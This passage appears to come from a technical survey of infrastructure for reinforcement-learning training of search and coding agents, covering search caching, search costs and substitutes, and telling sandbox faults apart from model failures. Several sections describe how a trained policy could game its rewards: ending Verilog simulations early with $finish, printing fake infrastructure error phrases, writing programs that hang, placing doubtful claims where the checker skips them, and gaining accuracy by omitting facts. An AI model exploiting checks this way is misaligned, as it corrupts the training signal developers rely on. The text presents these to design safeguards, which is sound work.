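| MTA-Agent's dataset, replay | 46.34% |
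| MTA-Agent's dataset, live tools | 48.66% |

The last two rows use the same questions, and replay scored 2.3 points lower than live training, keeping about 81% of live training's improvement over the untrained model. Replay was slightly ahead on one benchmark but 5.6 points behind on the team's own test set, a gap of ten questions out of 178. The paper emphasizes that replay did better than live training on the existing datasets, but that comparison changes the questions as well as the tools.

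The stored keys combine the search query with the question the agent is trying to answer, so the dictionary can return a summary written for that question. This could also make matching less precise. If the system compares complete keys, the keys for two different queries about the same long question will share most of their text, and their similarity may exceed 0.75 even when the queries are for different facts.

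### Precomputed image searches

Some tools accept so few different requests that developers can store every possible result before training. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for image search. Its agent can search only with the original image from the question, so the researchers ran each training and test image through Google Lens once and saved the pictures and page titles of the ten most relevant results. Every later image search finds an exact match in the cache.

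For text searches, the agent used a local copy of Wikipedia during training and live Google search in the main evaluation. After one epoch, a model trained with the local copy averaged 48.83% on five benchmarks, and one trained with live text search scored 1.88 points higher. Tool calls took 457 seconds in the local run and 6,018 seconds in the live one. Both models used the same stored image results, so the comparison does not show whether the image cache affected training. Live image search could return different results if Google's had changed since the researchers collected them.

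The method fails when the policy can influence the request. If the agent could crop the image before searching, there would be far too many possible requests to compute all the results in advance.

### Stored failures and stale pages

If a search times out and the cache stores the error, a retry reads the same error from the cache. With eight rollouts per prompt and ten epochs, one stored failure could affect 80 calls. The usual safeguard is to store only successful responses, as Liu and colleagues do.

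Recognizing a failure is harder when the tool returns it as ordinary text. *MTA-Agent* describes a filter that rejects responses that are shorter than ten characters, begin with words like "error", or contain phrases like "timeout" or "rate limit exceeded". Such a filter could also reject a valid page about network timeouts. Empty results are difficult too, since "no results found" may be the correct response to a search for evidence of an invented fact. The filter does accept "no text detected" as a valid result from image text recognition. A cache should also keep results from failed unit tests. There seem to be no published measurements of how many failures get past such filters or how much those failures affect training.

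A long expiry time allows cached pages to become outdated. Periodic refreshes also limit their age, but fresher results are not always better for training. In *QUEST*, the cache starts to fill while the researchers are writing the tasks, many of which concern trending topics. A page saved then may fit the scoring criteria better than today's version. A claim checker has no such criteria, so an outdated page can directly cause it to reject a true claim about a recent event.

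Developers can also choose questions whose answers are unlikely to change, and *MTA-Agent*'s pipeline checks for this when it creates a question. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of cache age on the trained policy.

### Matches that answer another question

Researchers have measured wrong matches in systems that answer users' questions, but not in reinforcement learning. *MeanCache* (2024) reports a test with 700 queries that had no true match in the cache. GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache, returned a stored answer for 233 of them (33%), and the paper's own method did so for 89 (13%).

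*GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) gives a more favorable result. At a threshold of 0.8, up to 68.8% of queries were hits, and more than 97% of the hits were correct. Even an error rate of 3% would matter for a claim checker, though. With 33 searches per answer and the same hit rate, about half of all answers would get at least one wrong result:

```
1 − (1 − 0.688 · 0.03)^33 ≈ 0.50
```

Raising the similarity threshold reduces wrong matches but also loses correct ones. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that two ways of asking for Nvidia's share price have a similarity of only about 0.65, while "check email" and "send email" look almost the same. Claims often differ in just one name or number, such as a birth year of 1912 or 1921, and the checker may need to verify exactly that detail.

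A near match does less harm if the stored result still contains the right information. *KGCache* (2026), which concerns question answering from a database of linked facts, tested this by comparing the cached material with what a normal search would have returned. On one of its two datasets, the cached and searched material differed at every threshold that produced cache hits, but at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 the final answers scored within 1.2 percentage points of those from a system without a cache.

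Besides setting a strict similarity threshold, developers can require names, numbers and dates to match exactly. They can also rerun a sample of cache hits on the live engine and count how often the reward changes. That count would be more useful than a similarity score because it measures the error that reaches the trainer.

### Policies that learn what the cache contains

A cache can also change which queries the policy learns to write. *MTA-Agent*'s replay dictionary returns evidence for queries it contains and an error for any others, and the agent's search loop ends after two failed tool calls in a row. Training on these outcomes could teach the policy to favor queries like those already in the dictionary, even if a new query would find better evidence on the live web.

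Sending cache misses to the live search engine removes most of this incentive, because every query can then return a result. Some bias may remain in asynchronous training, where early batches contain more of the rollouts that finish sooner, including those with cached queries.

*GroupTravelBench* handles cache misses by having a language model write a plausible response based on the eight most similar stored calls. The system logs these responses separately from the main cache so developers can later replace them with real ones. In training, a simulated response would avoid the penalty for new queries, but the policy might learn from facts that the simulator made up.

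None of these studies measures whether a policy has learned the contents of its cache. A rising hit rate isn't enough to show this, because the rate can also rise as the cache grows. TVCACHE's hit rate for database queries rose from 27% to 57% during training, and its developers attribute such increases to the growing graph. They could separate the two causes by freezing one copy of the cache and testing queries from early and late checkpoints against it. If the later queries hit more often, the policy has moved toward what was stored, although it may also have learned to write more standard queries.

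The closest evidence comes from *ProMMSearchAgent*, which took 246 cases where the trained agent had searched for text, kept its queries the same and changed only the search engine. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with live Google results and 56.1% with the local Wikipedia search used in training, so its queries worked outside the training environment. But Google covers much more than Wikipedia. A local search engine also returns something for almost any query, so during training the agent never faced the penalty that a replay dictionary gives for an unfamiliar query.

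## The price of live search and its cheaper substitutes

Searches that miss the cache go to a provider, which usually charges by the call. The bill for a training run is

```
cost = steps · answers per step · calls per answer · price per call
```

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, use a price of $1 per 1,000 searches, based on Serper's price list. The running example, with 33 searches to check each answer, would then cost

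```
200 · 512 · 33 · $0.001 ≈ $3,379
```

or about $17 per step. The longer answers from Chen and colleagues' trained model, with about 40 claims each, would raise the total to $4,096.

The price per call varies widely. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates costs using a Serper tier at $0.75 per 1,000 calls, which would reduce the $3,379 to $2,534. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a competing service, SerpAPI, at $5 per 1,000, which would raise it to $16,896. Providers change their prices, so a budget should start from the current price list and include retries if the provider charges for failed calls.

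For a claim checker, reading the search results can cost more than finding them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured VeriScore on 50 answers and found that it used about 33 searches and 336,000 language model input tokens per answer. At $1 per 1,000 searches, the searches cost 3.3 cents per answer. The input tokens cost about the same with a language model priced at 10 cents per million, and would cost more than the searches with a more expensive model. The whole running example would need about 34 billion input tokens.

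### Estimates for published systems

Zhou and colleagues estimated the search fees for three published research agents from the training details that their developers had reported.

| System | Assumed searches per task | Estimated search fees |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | 15 | over $4,300 |
| WebExplorer | 15 | over $2,918 |
| ASearcher | 3.5 | over $360 |

The estimates cover only the main training run, not any earlier experiments. They also depend heavily on the assumed number of searches. With 15 searches per task, the estimate for ASearcher would be about $1,540.

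Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model using GRPO with live search. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes, and 50 steps cost about $350. At that rate, a 200-step run would cost about $1,400 and take roughly three to four days.

The number of calls per answer can change during training, because the policy decides how often to search. In the first stage of Qu and colleagues' run, tool calls fell sharply as the agent stopped repeating searches. In the second stage they rose again, as the agent learned to read more pages and send several queries at once. A budget based on the first few steps could therefore be far off. The ASearcher estimate has this weakness, since its 3.5 searches come from the initial phase of training.

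### A local copy of part of the web

*LiteResearcher* describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches a local collection of about 32 million web pages during reinforcement learning. The collection started with about 10 million pages, and Qu and colleagues expanded it while writing the training questions:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from articles, such as Wikipedia pages and BBC news.
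2. Another prompt filters out questions that are vague, too easy or likely to have a different answer later.
3. For each remaining question, a program searches the live web and adds the pages it finds to the collection.
4. The system deletes the article that the question came from, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere.

The expansion took about 220,000 searches, each returning around 100 results, and cost about $220. During training, the agent then made 45.8 million searches and read 27.4 million pages, a total of 73.2 million calls. At a flat $1 per 1,000, those calls would have cost about $73,000. Using separate prices for searches and page reads, Qu and colleagues estimate a cost of $59,000 to $243,000, depending on the search provider.

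The zero cost given for local calls leaves out the hardware. The search index alone uses about 200 GB of memory as a cache, and a database holds the full text of every page. But these costs don't grow with each call, so the local system has a larger advantage in long runs.

Local search is also much faster. A search takes about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 for Serper, and reading a page takes 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9 for the online reading service. With 500 calls running at once, all 73.2 million would take about 6.6 days online and 6.4 hours locally. Part of the speed comes from storing one embedding per page, whereas most systems split pages into many chunks and store one per chunk. This makes the index about ten times smaller, but searches can miss details that a page's title and summary don't mention.

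In the running example, a local search engine handling 100 calls at once could complete a step's searches in about 25 seconds, compared with 338 seconds at a provider's limit of 50 searches per second.

The collection is less realistic than live search mainly because its pages were selected for the training questions. The agent is therefore more likely to find useful pages there than it would be for an arbitrary question on the live web. This matters even more for a claim checker, because the policy decides which claims to make. If a claim is true but obscure and the collection has no page about it, the checker will mark the claim as unsupported. Qu and colleagues avoid this problem because they use a language model to compute the reward by comparing the agent's final answer with a reference answer.

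### An invented web

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a web that contains only invented people, places and organizations. A program first creates the facts and the links between them, such as who founded which company. A language model then writes a Wikipedia-style page for each of about 3,600 entities.

To make sure the agent can find each fact, the program tries 15 queries for every link and keeps the link only if at least five return the right page. Questions come from chains of up to 12 links, and some combine two chains, such as by asking which of two people is older. The program produces over 41,000 questions whose answers the agent can reach by searching.

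Because the facts are invented, the model can't have learned them in earlier training and has to search for them. The reference answers also agree with the pages, whereas with real questions and an old copy of Wikipedia, a correct answer can get no reward because the reference answer is outdated.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that training on the live web with 30,000 questions, eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout takes 720,000 calls, and they put the fees at over $500 per run. Those calls cover only one pass through the questions and would cost $720 at $1 per 1,000 calls. The five passes they used for their own models would cost $3,600.

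The drawback is that this web is unusually easy. Every question has an answer, and the pages come from one consistent set of facts, so the agent gets little practice at choosing between sources that contradict each other or deciding when to give up.

### A language model in place of the search engine

The third substitute uses a language model instead of retrieving pages. In ZeroSearch (Sun et al., 2025), the model receives the agent's query and writes what a search engine might have returned. There are no search fees, but the developer pays for the GPU time needed to generate text for every search.

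Qu and colleagues object that a search simulator can't reproduce full web pages. An agent trained with one may learn to write queries and read short results but get little practice at opening a page and finding a fact in it. The simulator can also invent facts. For a claim checker this would defeat the purpose, because the "evidence" for a claim would come from another language model's memory.

*SearchGym* compares ZeroSearch with other methods on seven question-answering datasets, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the search source for the tests. The table gives the average scores for 7-billion-parameter models.

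| Training | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 52.6% | 39.7% |
| SearchGym | 58.6% | 46.5% |

ZeroSearch, which simulates search during training, did about as well as Search-R1 with GRPO on the base model, although Search-R1 retrieves real Wikipedia text. Replacing GRPO with PPO raised Search-R1's score by 13 points on one model and lowered it by 3 on the other. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than whether search is real or simulated, so the table can't show which search source is better.

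### Recorded attempts

Another way to avoid search fees is to train on a fixed set of recorded attempts. Zhou and colleagues collected 33,000 successful research attempts by stronger models and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OffSeeker, to imitate them. They then had OffSeeker make several attempts at each task, which a language model scored, and formed about 21,000 pairs from the two best and two worst attempts. They trained OffSeeker on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

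This training needs no new searches, and Zhou and colleagues list its search cost as zero, but collecting the data required live searches. In a sample, their tasks took an average of 11.2 tool calls, so 33,000 attempts would involve roughly 370,000 calls. If these were all searches at $1 per 1,000, they would cost about $370, slightly more than the 50-step GRPO run. Rejected attempts and the attempts for the preference pairs would add to this, but other developers can reuse the data without paying for the searches again.

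A model trained on recorded attempts also can't explore, because the recordings contain only the search strategies that earlier models used. A policy trained with GRPO can discover a new strategy and learn from the result.

### Performance on the live web

All three projects tested their finished agents with live search. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch (xbench in the table) are sets of difficult questions that usually require several searches.

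| Agent | Search during training | GAIA | xbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher-4B, before reinforcement learning | – | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| LiteResearcher-4B, after reinforcement learning | Local pages | 71.3% | 78.0% |
| SearchGym, 7B | Invented pages | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| ASearcher, 7B | Local pages | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| ASearcher, 7B | Live web | 38.8% | 32.0% |
| OffSeeker, 8B | Recorded attempts | 51.5% | 49.0% |
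| WebExplorer, 8B | Live web | 47.6% | 53.0% |

Scores are comparable only within the same paper. For example, in the SearchGym and ASearcher rows, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct.

LiteResearcher provides the best evidence that training on local pages transfers to the live web. All its reinforcement learning used local pages, yet its scores on the live web rose by about 16 and 14 points. It had some earlier exposure to the live web, because its initial training used 68,000 attempts that another agent had made with online search. Qu and colleagues also compare it with AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live web, which scored 63.9% and 70.0%. The two agents had different training data and methods, so the comparison does not show that local search is better.

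SearchGym's lead on GAIA is small. Its agent solved 44 of the 103 questions (42.7%), compared with 40 (38.8%) for the version of ASearcher trained on the live web. Zhang and colleagues found that two other design choices made a large difference. SearchGym's score fell to 35.9% without a separate tool for opening pages, and to 34.0% when easy and hard questions were mixed together. Both are below the live-trained ASearcher's score. An agent can evidently learn useful search skills from invented pages, but the experiment does not show that it learns more from them than from real ones.

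OffSeeker and WebExplorer each scored higher than the other on three of the six tests that Zhou and colleagues ran. This result supports the claim in the paper's full title that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need", at least for models of about this size. But some of the other results they collected favor reinforcement learning. It raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, a difficult set of Chinese search questions. DeepDive's 9-billion-parameter model, however, went from 15.7% to 15.1% on the same test after reinforcement learning. The estimated search fees for training the main DeepDive model were more than $4,300.

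None of these comparisons changes only the search source. The earlier experiments with replayed searches and a local Wikipedia come closer, and the agents lost about two points in both. Together with LiteResearcher's gains, this suggests that a policy can learn most of its search skills offline. A short final stage of training on the live web might recover part of the loss, but none of these papers measures that.

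### Checklists prepared before training

The substitutes described so far replace searches the agent makes while it works. When the reward itself depends on fact-checking, developers can do most of the searching before training begins. Li and colleagues at Baidu do this in their KLCF method.

The original model writes eight answers to each training question. Another model extracts the individual claims and checks them against a stored copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. Removing duplicates and minor details from the supported claims leaves a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

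During reinforcement learning, a verifier compares each new answer with the checklist. It marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The main part of the reward is

```
recall    = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)
precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)
truth     = average truthfulness score of all claims in the answer

reward    = 0.25 · recall + 0.25 · precision + 0.5 · truth
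```

Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality. Suppose an answer agrees with seven of 11 items, contradicts one and omits three. Its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.8. Its recall is 7/11, or 0.64, its precision is 7/8, or 0.88, and this part of the reward is about 0.78.

The next table shows the average cost of checking one answer, with calls running in parallel. FActScore is another checker that looks up each claim separately.

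| Checker | Time | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 10.6 s | 52 | 56,678 |
| VeriScore | 10.9 s | 33 | 334,078 |
| KLCF | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,453 |

Li and colleagues report that a whole training step takes 127 seconds with KLCF and 1,056 with FActScore. They call this a 5.4-fold reduction, but 1,056 / 127 is about 8.3. KLCF's speed-up over VeriScore in the single-answer test is also 5.4-fold, so the figure may belong to that comparison.

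KLCF's training batch is the same size as in the running example. KLCF saves 929 seconds per step, and the preparation took 20 hours, so the time saved would exceed the preparation time after about 78 steps. Over 200 steps, computing rewards would take about 7 hours, compared with 59 for FActScore. Later runs can reuse the checklists and the truthfulness model.

The main weakness is that the reward depends on the original model's knowledge. If the policy writes a true fact that never appeared in the eight sample answers, the checklist gives it no credit, and the truthfulness model has no reliable basis for scoring it. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to express its existing knowledge more reliably, not to learn new facts. The method would suit a search agent less well, since its job is to find facts missing from the original model's knowledge.

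Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Li and colleagues used only the truthfulness model, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to be accurate by leaving things out. Its FActScore rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but its recall on another test, LongWiki, dropped from 0.66 to 0.37. The full reward raised the FActScore to 61.2% and recall slightly, to 0.68. Training with FActScore as the reward gave a FActScore of 54.8% and recall of 0.53.

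A second experiment started from a model that had already had further training. In that experiment, the FActScore reward produced a higher FActScore than KLCF (57.6% versus 55.7%), but KLCF again had much better recall. The evaluations relied largely on stored copies of Wikipedia, so they provide little evidence about claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

### Checking a whole answer in one pass

VeriFastScore, a checker by Rajendhran and colleagues, keeps live search but uses it less than VeriScore does. For an average answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 language-model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more calls to verify the claims. VeriFastScore searches for each sentence instead of each claim. It then gives the answer and all the search results to a single 8-billion-parameter model, which lists the claims and marks each one as supported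 or unsupported.

| Average per answer | VeriScore | VeriFastScore |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 23 | 14 |
| Search fees at $0.75 per 1,000 | $0.01725 | $0.0105 |
| Search time | 21.4 s | 13.5 s |
| Language-model time | 83.0 s | 9.5 s |

For 102,400 answers of this length, search fees would fall from $1,766 to $1,075. At 50 searches per second, the searches for one step would take 143 seconds instead of 236.

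Rajendhran and colleagues report an overall speed-up of 6.6 times, but the average times in the table give only about 4.5 (104.4 / 23.0). They may have averaged the speed-ups for individual answers, which can give a higher number. The ratio of average times is more relevant to the total checking time in a training run. Chen and colleagues' parallel version of VeriScore already takes less than 5 seconds per answer, so the more important saving here is in the number of calls.

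The savings come with some loss of accuracy. VeriFastScore's scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. It gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and missed 15%. In a manual review of 401 claims, about 8.5% of its verdicts were wrong, and in three-quarters of those cases it had accepted an unsupported claim. In reinforcement learning, each such error would reward the policy for making a claim without evidence.

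The review also found that the checker missed claims in 29% of the 21 answers. In half of those cases, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. A policy could learn to exploit this by putting its doubtful claims at the beginning.

Rajendhran and colleagues consider the checker less suitable for reinforcement learning because it still has to write out the full list of claims and verdicts. They tried training a version to produce only a score, which would have been faster, but it reached just 45% accuracy on new answers and they abandoned it.

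## Telling infrastructure failures from model failures

When a test run hits its 30-second limit, the policy may have written an infinite loop, or the program may be correct and the host overloaded. The reward worker gets the same timeout error in both cases. Out-of-memory failures are just as ambiguous, because a program can use up the memory itself or be killed when another program on the same host does.

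Mistaking an infrastructure failure for a model failure, or the reverse, harms training. In a group of eight answers with four correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1. If a host failure changes the reward for one of them to 0, its advantage becomes −0.77, and the update makes a correct answer less likely. But if the trainer treats every timeout as an infrastructure failure, the policy can avoid a reward of 0 by writing programs that hang.

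As with time limits, measuring processor time helps tell these failures apart. An infinite loop normally uses close to the full 30 seconds, while a correct program on an overloaded host might get only 5. But a program that waits forever for input uses almost none, even though the policy is also at fault there.

### How much these faults matter

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives figures from before and after a large repair effort. Early in training the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, some runs crashed, but more often the reward rose slowly. The KwaiKAT Team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it and trying new variants. The team then audited early rollouts and found sandbox faults in roughly 16% of them, which would be about 82 of the 512 answers in each step of the running example. If such faults occurred independently, about three-quarters of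 groups of eight answers would contain at least one fault (1 − 0.84^8 ≈ 0.75).

| Fault | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts that made a rollout invalid | 6–7% of rollouts | below 1% |
| Verifiers reading wrong environment variables | 6–7% of samples | below 1% |
| All sandbox faults | about 16% | below 2% |

The timeouts came from nearly full disks. Training pulled many large container images at once, and at peak times the disks were about 95% full. The software that frees disk space ran almost continuously, which slowed some sandboxes so much that they timed out. The team began removing images early if the next steps were unlikely to need them, and disk usage fell to about 60%.

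The wrong verdicts came from a bug in the team's own framework. When the framework created a remote sandbox, it set environment variables (named settings that programs read) that could override the system's configuration. Some verifiers read the wrong values and returned incorrect results. These checks finished normally, so longer time limits or retries would not have helped. At a rate of 6.5%, about 33 of 512 answers would get the wrong reward.

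After the repairs, training collapsed about a tenth as often. The report does not describe a run in which only the sandbox changed, so other changes to the training may explain some of the improvement. It also doesn't give the size of the audited sample.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated everyday apps and unit tests check the apps' final state. Before they stabilized the AppWorld server, their runs leveled off at about 47% of tasks completed. Comparable runs afterwards reached 73 to 74% under the same evaluation. The new server limits each worker's memory, repairs workers that stop responding, and keeps the episodes' states separate.

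That gain of about 26 points is larger than the effect of any training choice Pu and colleagues tested. Reducing the group from 32 rollouts to 8, for example, lowered the score by 16.4 points. But they can't say how much of the gain came from marking fewer correct answers wrong and how much from losing fewer episodes. The runs before and after were also similar, not identical.

Both teams made the environment more reliable, which reduces faults regardless of how the trainer classifies them, so neither case isolates the effect of fault handling. Measuring the value of the classification rule would require training twice on the same unreliable system and changing only how the trainer treats failures.

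### Deciding who caused a failure

Pu and colleagues let the AppWorld server decide, because it can observe the worker processes. It classifies failures as follows:

| What happened | Responsible |
|---|---|
| The policy's code loops until the episode reaches a limit | Policy |
| The episode uses up its own memory allowance | Policy |
| The policy's requests corrupt only its own episode | Policy |
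| The worker runs out of memory because of another episode | Server |
| A worker process crashes or stops responding | Server |
| Corrupted state spreads between episodes | Server |
| A request fails inside the serving system | Server |

Suppose episodes A and B run on the same worker. A's code keeps allocating memory until the operating system kills the worker, which ends both episodes. A gets a reward of 0, as it would for a wrong answer. B didn't cause the crash, so the trainer drops it before scoring the group.

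The rule depends on the server correctly diagnosing the cause of each failure. The policy can run arbitrary code inside the environment's own processes, so it might crash a worker in a way that looks like a server fault. The trainer would then discard a genuine failure, and the group would look better than it was. The server might also misattribute its own fault to the policy, and a good answer would get a zero. Pu and colleagues know of no way to make the diagnosis exact in this setting.

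They also didn't record how many episodes the server excluded, so it's unclear whether the rule removed a few episodes or a large share of the hard ones. They suggest retraining with every excluded episode scored as a failure to put an upper bound on the exclusions' effect, but they haven't done this.

Their second experiment, on software repair, used a simpler rule. Any rollout that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch received a reward of −0.2, while a patch that failed its tests received 0. As described, this rule makes no exception for a timeout caused by a slow host. An agent with a correct but unfinished patch could therefore score lower than one that submitted a wrong patch.

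Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, start from a list of errors. Their model, iCoder-27B, writes digital circuit designs and GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. An AI agent ran most of the experiments within rules set by human experts. One rule required every check to end as pass, fail or unjudged, and the agent decided which errors counted as unjudged.

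The agent settled on a closed list of infrastructure errors. If an error is on the list, the system retries the check a limited number of times, and if there is still no verdict, the answer counts as unjudged. Every other execution failure counts against the answer. The paper doesn't print the whole list, but it mentions compiler crashes, simulation timeouts, GPU failures, dropped requests and malformed input files as events that can prevent a verdict. An endless loop in the policy's design would also cause a simulation timeout, so the exact entry on the list matters a great deal.

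iCoder accepts a listed error only from a trusted channel that the model's code can't write to. If the system instead searched the program's output for phrases such as "GPU unavailable", a policy could learn to print that phrase whenever its kernel was wrong, and the trainer would not penalize the answer.

Two faults in iCoder's own test systems show why an error message alone can mislead. In one benchmark, the test program tried to open a missing input file and stopped before it reached the policy's design. In another, the installed simulator was the wrong version and supported different features of the hardware language, so a valid design could fail to compile as if the policy had made a syntax error. The evaluation now uses the simulator version that each benchmark specifies. The checking service also records a fingerprint of its own code and task files when it starts, and the result counts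 as unjudged if a component is missing or a file has changed.

Under both AppWorld's rule and iCoder's list, a failure counts against the policy unless there is positive evidence of an infrastructure fault. This removes an easy way to avoid a zero, but every new kind of infrastructure fault will lower the rewards of good answers until an engineer identifies it. If the fault affects only one kind of task, the model will look bad at that task.

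### Why iCoder requires an explicit pass

A check can also end with neither an error nor a verdict. Many circuit designs come with a testbench, a program that feeds signals into the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Some testbenches print a message when they find a mismatch. If the simulation stops before the first comparison, no such message appears, and a reward function that checks only for failure messages will count the run as a pass.

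During iCoder's development, the system rewarded answers when their testbenches exited without reporting a result. Training on such rewards could make the problem worse. In Verilog, a common language for circuit designs, the `$finish` command ends the simulation, so a policy that put it in its designs could earn full reward without implementing the circuit.

The system now gives a reward of 1 only if the official test program explicitly confirms the design's behavior. A missing confirmation counts as a failure unless the system has identified an infrastructure error. For testbenches that count mismatches, the result must show zero mismatches, at least one tested sample and no timeout. Without the second condition, "0 mismatches in 0 samples" would pass. For GPU tasks that require a new kernel, the checker also counts completed kernel launches, because a program could otherwise return the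 right numbers by calling an existing library.

The KwaiKAT Team applies a similar rule when it builds coding environments. A test command can report success even though the intended tests never ran, so the team's pipeline reads the test framework's structured results instead. The pipeline accepts an environment only if the framework finds more than 90% of the expected tests and the outcomes are the same across runs.

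Requiring an explicit pass will turn some unrecognized infrastructure faults into zero rewards. This is usually a smaller risk than giving a false pass, which the policy can learn to repeat. Random false failures weaken the training signal, but the policy can't exploit them. The iCoder paper presents the rule as a response to failures seen in development and doesn't measure the rule's effect on the finished model.

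### Faults that raise no error

The KwaiKAT Team's environment-variable bug caused no crash, timeout or missing verdict. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) studies a related silent fault, in which a value changes as it passes between the environment and the trainer.

Their main tool is a step ledger, a pair of records of the same run. A wrapper around the environment records every action it receives and every observation, reward and end-of-episode signal it returns. Another wrapper records what the trainer sent and received. If the records differ, a value changed between the trainer and the environment, and comparing them shows which step and field were affected.

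To test it, Gou and Lu used PPO to train policies for four simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pendulum and pushing an object with a robot arm. They introduced more than 20 kinds of faults, such as replacing the current observation with the previous one, setting rewards to zero, swapping values between two environments and leaving out steps. A fault could affect a single value, a small share of the values or all of them.

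Faults were hard to detect from learning curves. When a fault affected up to 10% of the values, checking whether the reward had risen enough during training caught at most 10% of runs, and comparing final rewards with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. Even when every value was wrong, the first check caught fewer than half of the runs. In the pendulum runs where every reward was set to zero, the training log showed a return of 0, the best possible score on that task, but the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

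The step ledger detected the fault in all 585 affected runs on the three tasks where Gou and Lu used it, and found no differences in 81 other runs. The perfect detection rate follows from the design, since a fault of this kind is by definition a difference between the two records. It is more useful to know that the ledger raised no false alarms and added a median of only 3% to training time on the pendulum task. However, Gou and Lu compared the records only after each run had finished, so the ledger couldn't have stopped a faulty run early.

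Most of these faults did little damage to the trained policy. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both learning-curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. But these tasks give a reward at every step, so one wrong value is a tiny part of the signal. A language model often gets one reward for a whole rollout, so a single wrong value can reverse the signal for thousands of tokens. Gou and Lu didn't test language models, and they warn that their finding may not hold when rewards are rare or tasks are long.

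The KwaiKAT Team found a silent fault of this type in language-model training. It came from the chat interface that many inference engines offer, which converts the conversation from text to tokens again at each turn. The new tokens can differ from the ones the policy generated, even though the text is the same. On tasks of about 200 turns, this happened in roughly 40% of samples. A trainer that uses the new tokens adjusts the probabilities of tokens the policy never generated. The team now bypasses the chat interface, and comparing the tokens recorded by the inference engine and the trainer would directly test whether the fix works.

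The ledger can't detect a fault inside the environment. If a verifier reads the wrong setting and gives a correct patch a 0, the sandbox sends that 0 to the trainer and their records match. The records would also match if a faulty crash recovery left the files inconsistent with the model's context, a problem Zhou and colleagues designed Belayer to prevent.

Faults in the trainer's own log need a separate check. In one mode, Gymnasium 1.3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, left the first reward out of most episodes' statistics. The ledger can't detect this because the values had crossed the boundary correctly. Gou and Lu detected such faults by keeping a second record of episode counts, lengths and returns next to the environment.

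In iCoder, a limit on prompt length silently removed more than two-thirds of the validation tasks from one benchmark, so the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts. Comparing the number of tasks sent with the number scored would have revealed this.

### Testing the checker during training

Engineers can find faults in the checker most easily by testing it on answers whose correct verdict they already know. The Sandman team does this before training, with a correct patch and an empty one. However, a weak test may reject an empty patch but still accept one that is almost right. Some of iCoder's tasks include a harder case. When the pipeline creates a task by changing what an existing design should do, the new reference solution must pass the new test and the old one must fail it.

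A check before training can't find faults that appear only under load, such as the KwaiKAT Team's full disks. Engineers can therefore mix known answers into the normal traffic throughout the run. Eight per step would add 1.6% to the 512 checks in the running example. If a fault corrupts 6.5% of verdicts at random, those eight have a 42% chance of revealing it in a given step, and the chance reaches 93% within five steps:

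```
1 − (1 − 0.065)^40 ≈ 0.93
```

A bug that affects only a few tasks will take longer to find, so the known answers should rotate through all of them.

Engineers can also use known answers to test the attribution rule. A program with a deliberate infinite loop should get a zero, and so should one that exits before the tests finish. If an engineer kills the worker while it is checking a correct answer, the result should be unjudged. Any other outcome means the trainer is confusing model failures with infrastructure failures.

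Comparing failure rates across hosts can reveal problems that are hard to see in single errors. Suppose 16 hosts share each step's 512 checks and 2% of all checks time out. Over ten steps, each host handles 320 checks and should have about six timeouts. A host with 20 almost certainly has a problem, even though each of its timeouts could pass for a slow program. This comparison requires the scheduler to assign answers to hosts at random. If all the answers to one prompt go to the same host, timeouts caused by a hard task will look like a fault in that host.

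Failure rates for each task help identify failures that the hosts didn't cause. If all eight answers to a prompt time out on eight different hosts, the hosts are probably fine. Engineers can then run the reference solution. If it also times out, the test is broken or the time limit is too short. If it passes quickly, the policy's programs are probably at fault. For a single doubtful timeout, engineers can rerun the answer alone on an idle host. A program with an infinite loop will time out again, while a correct one that was short of processor time should finish.

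Training should stop when too many answers go unjudged. iCoder has such a rule, although the paper doesn't give the threshold. In the running example, a normal rate of about 1% would leave five answers per step unjudged, and a 5% limit would stop the run at 26. Timeouts at the rate the KwaiKAT Team measured would affect about 33 answers per step, enough to stop the run if the system recognized them as infrastructure failures.

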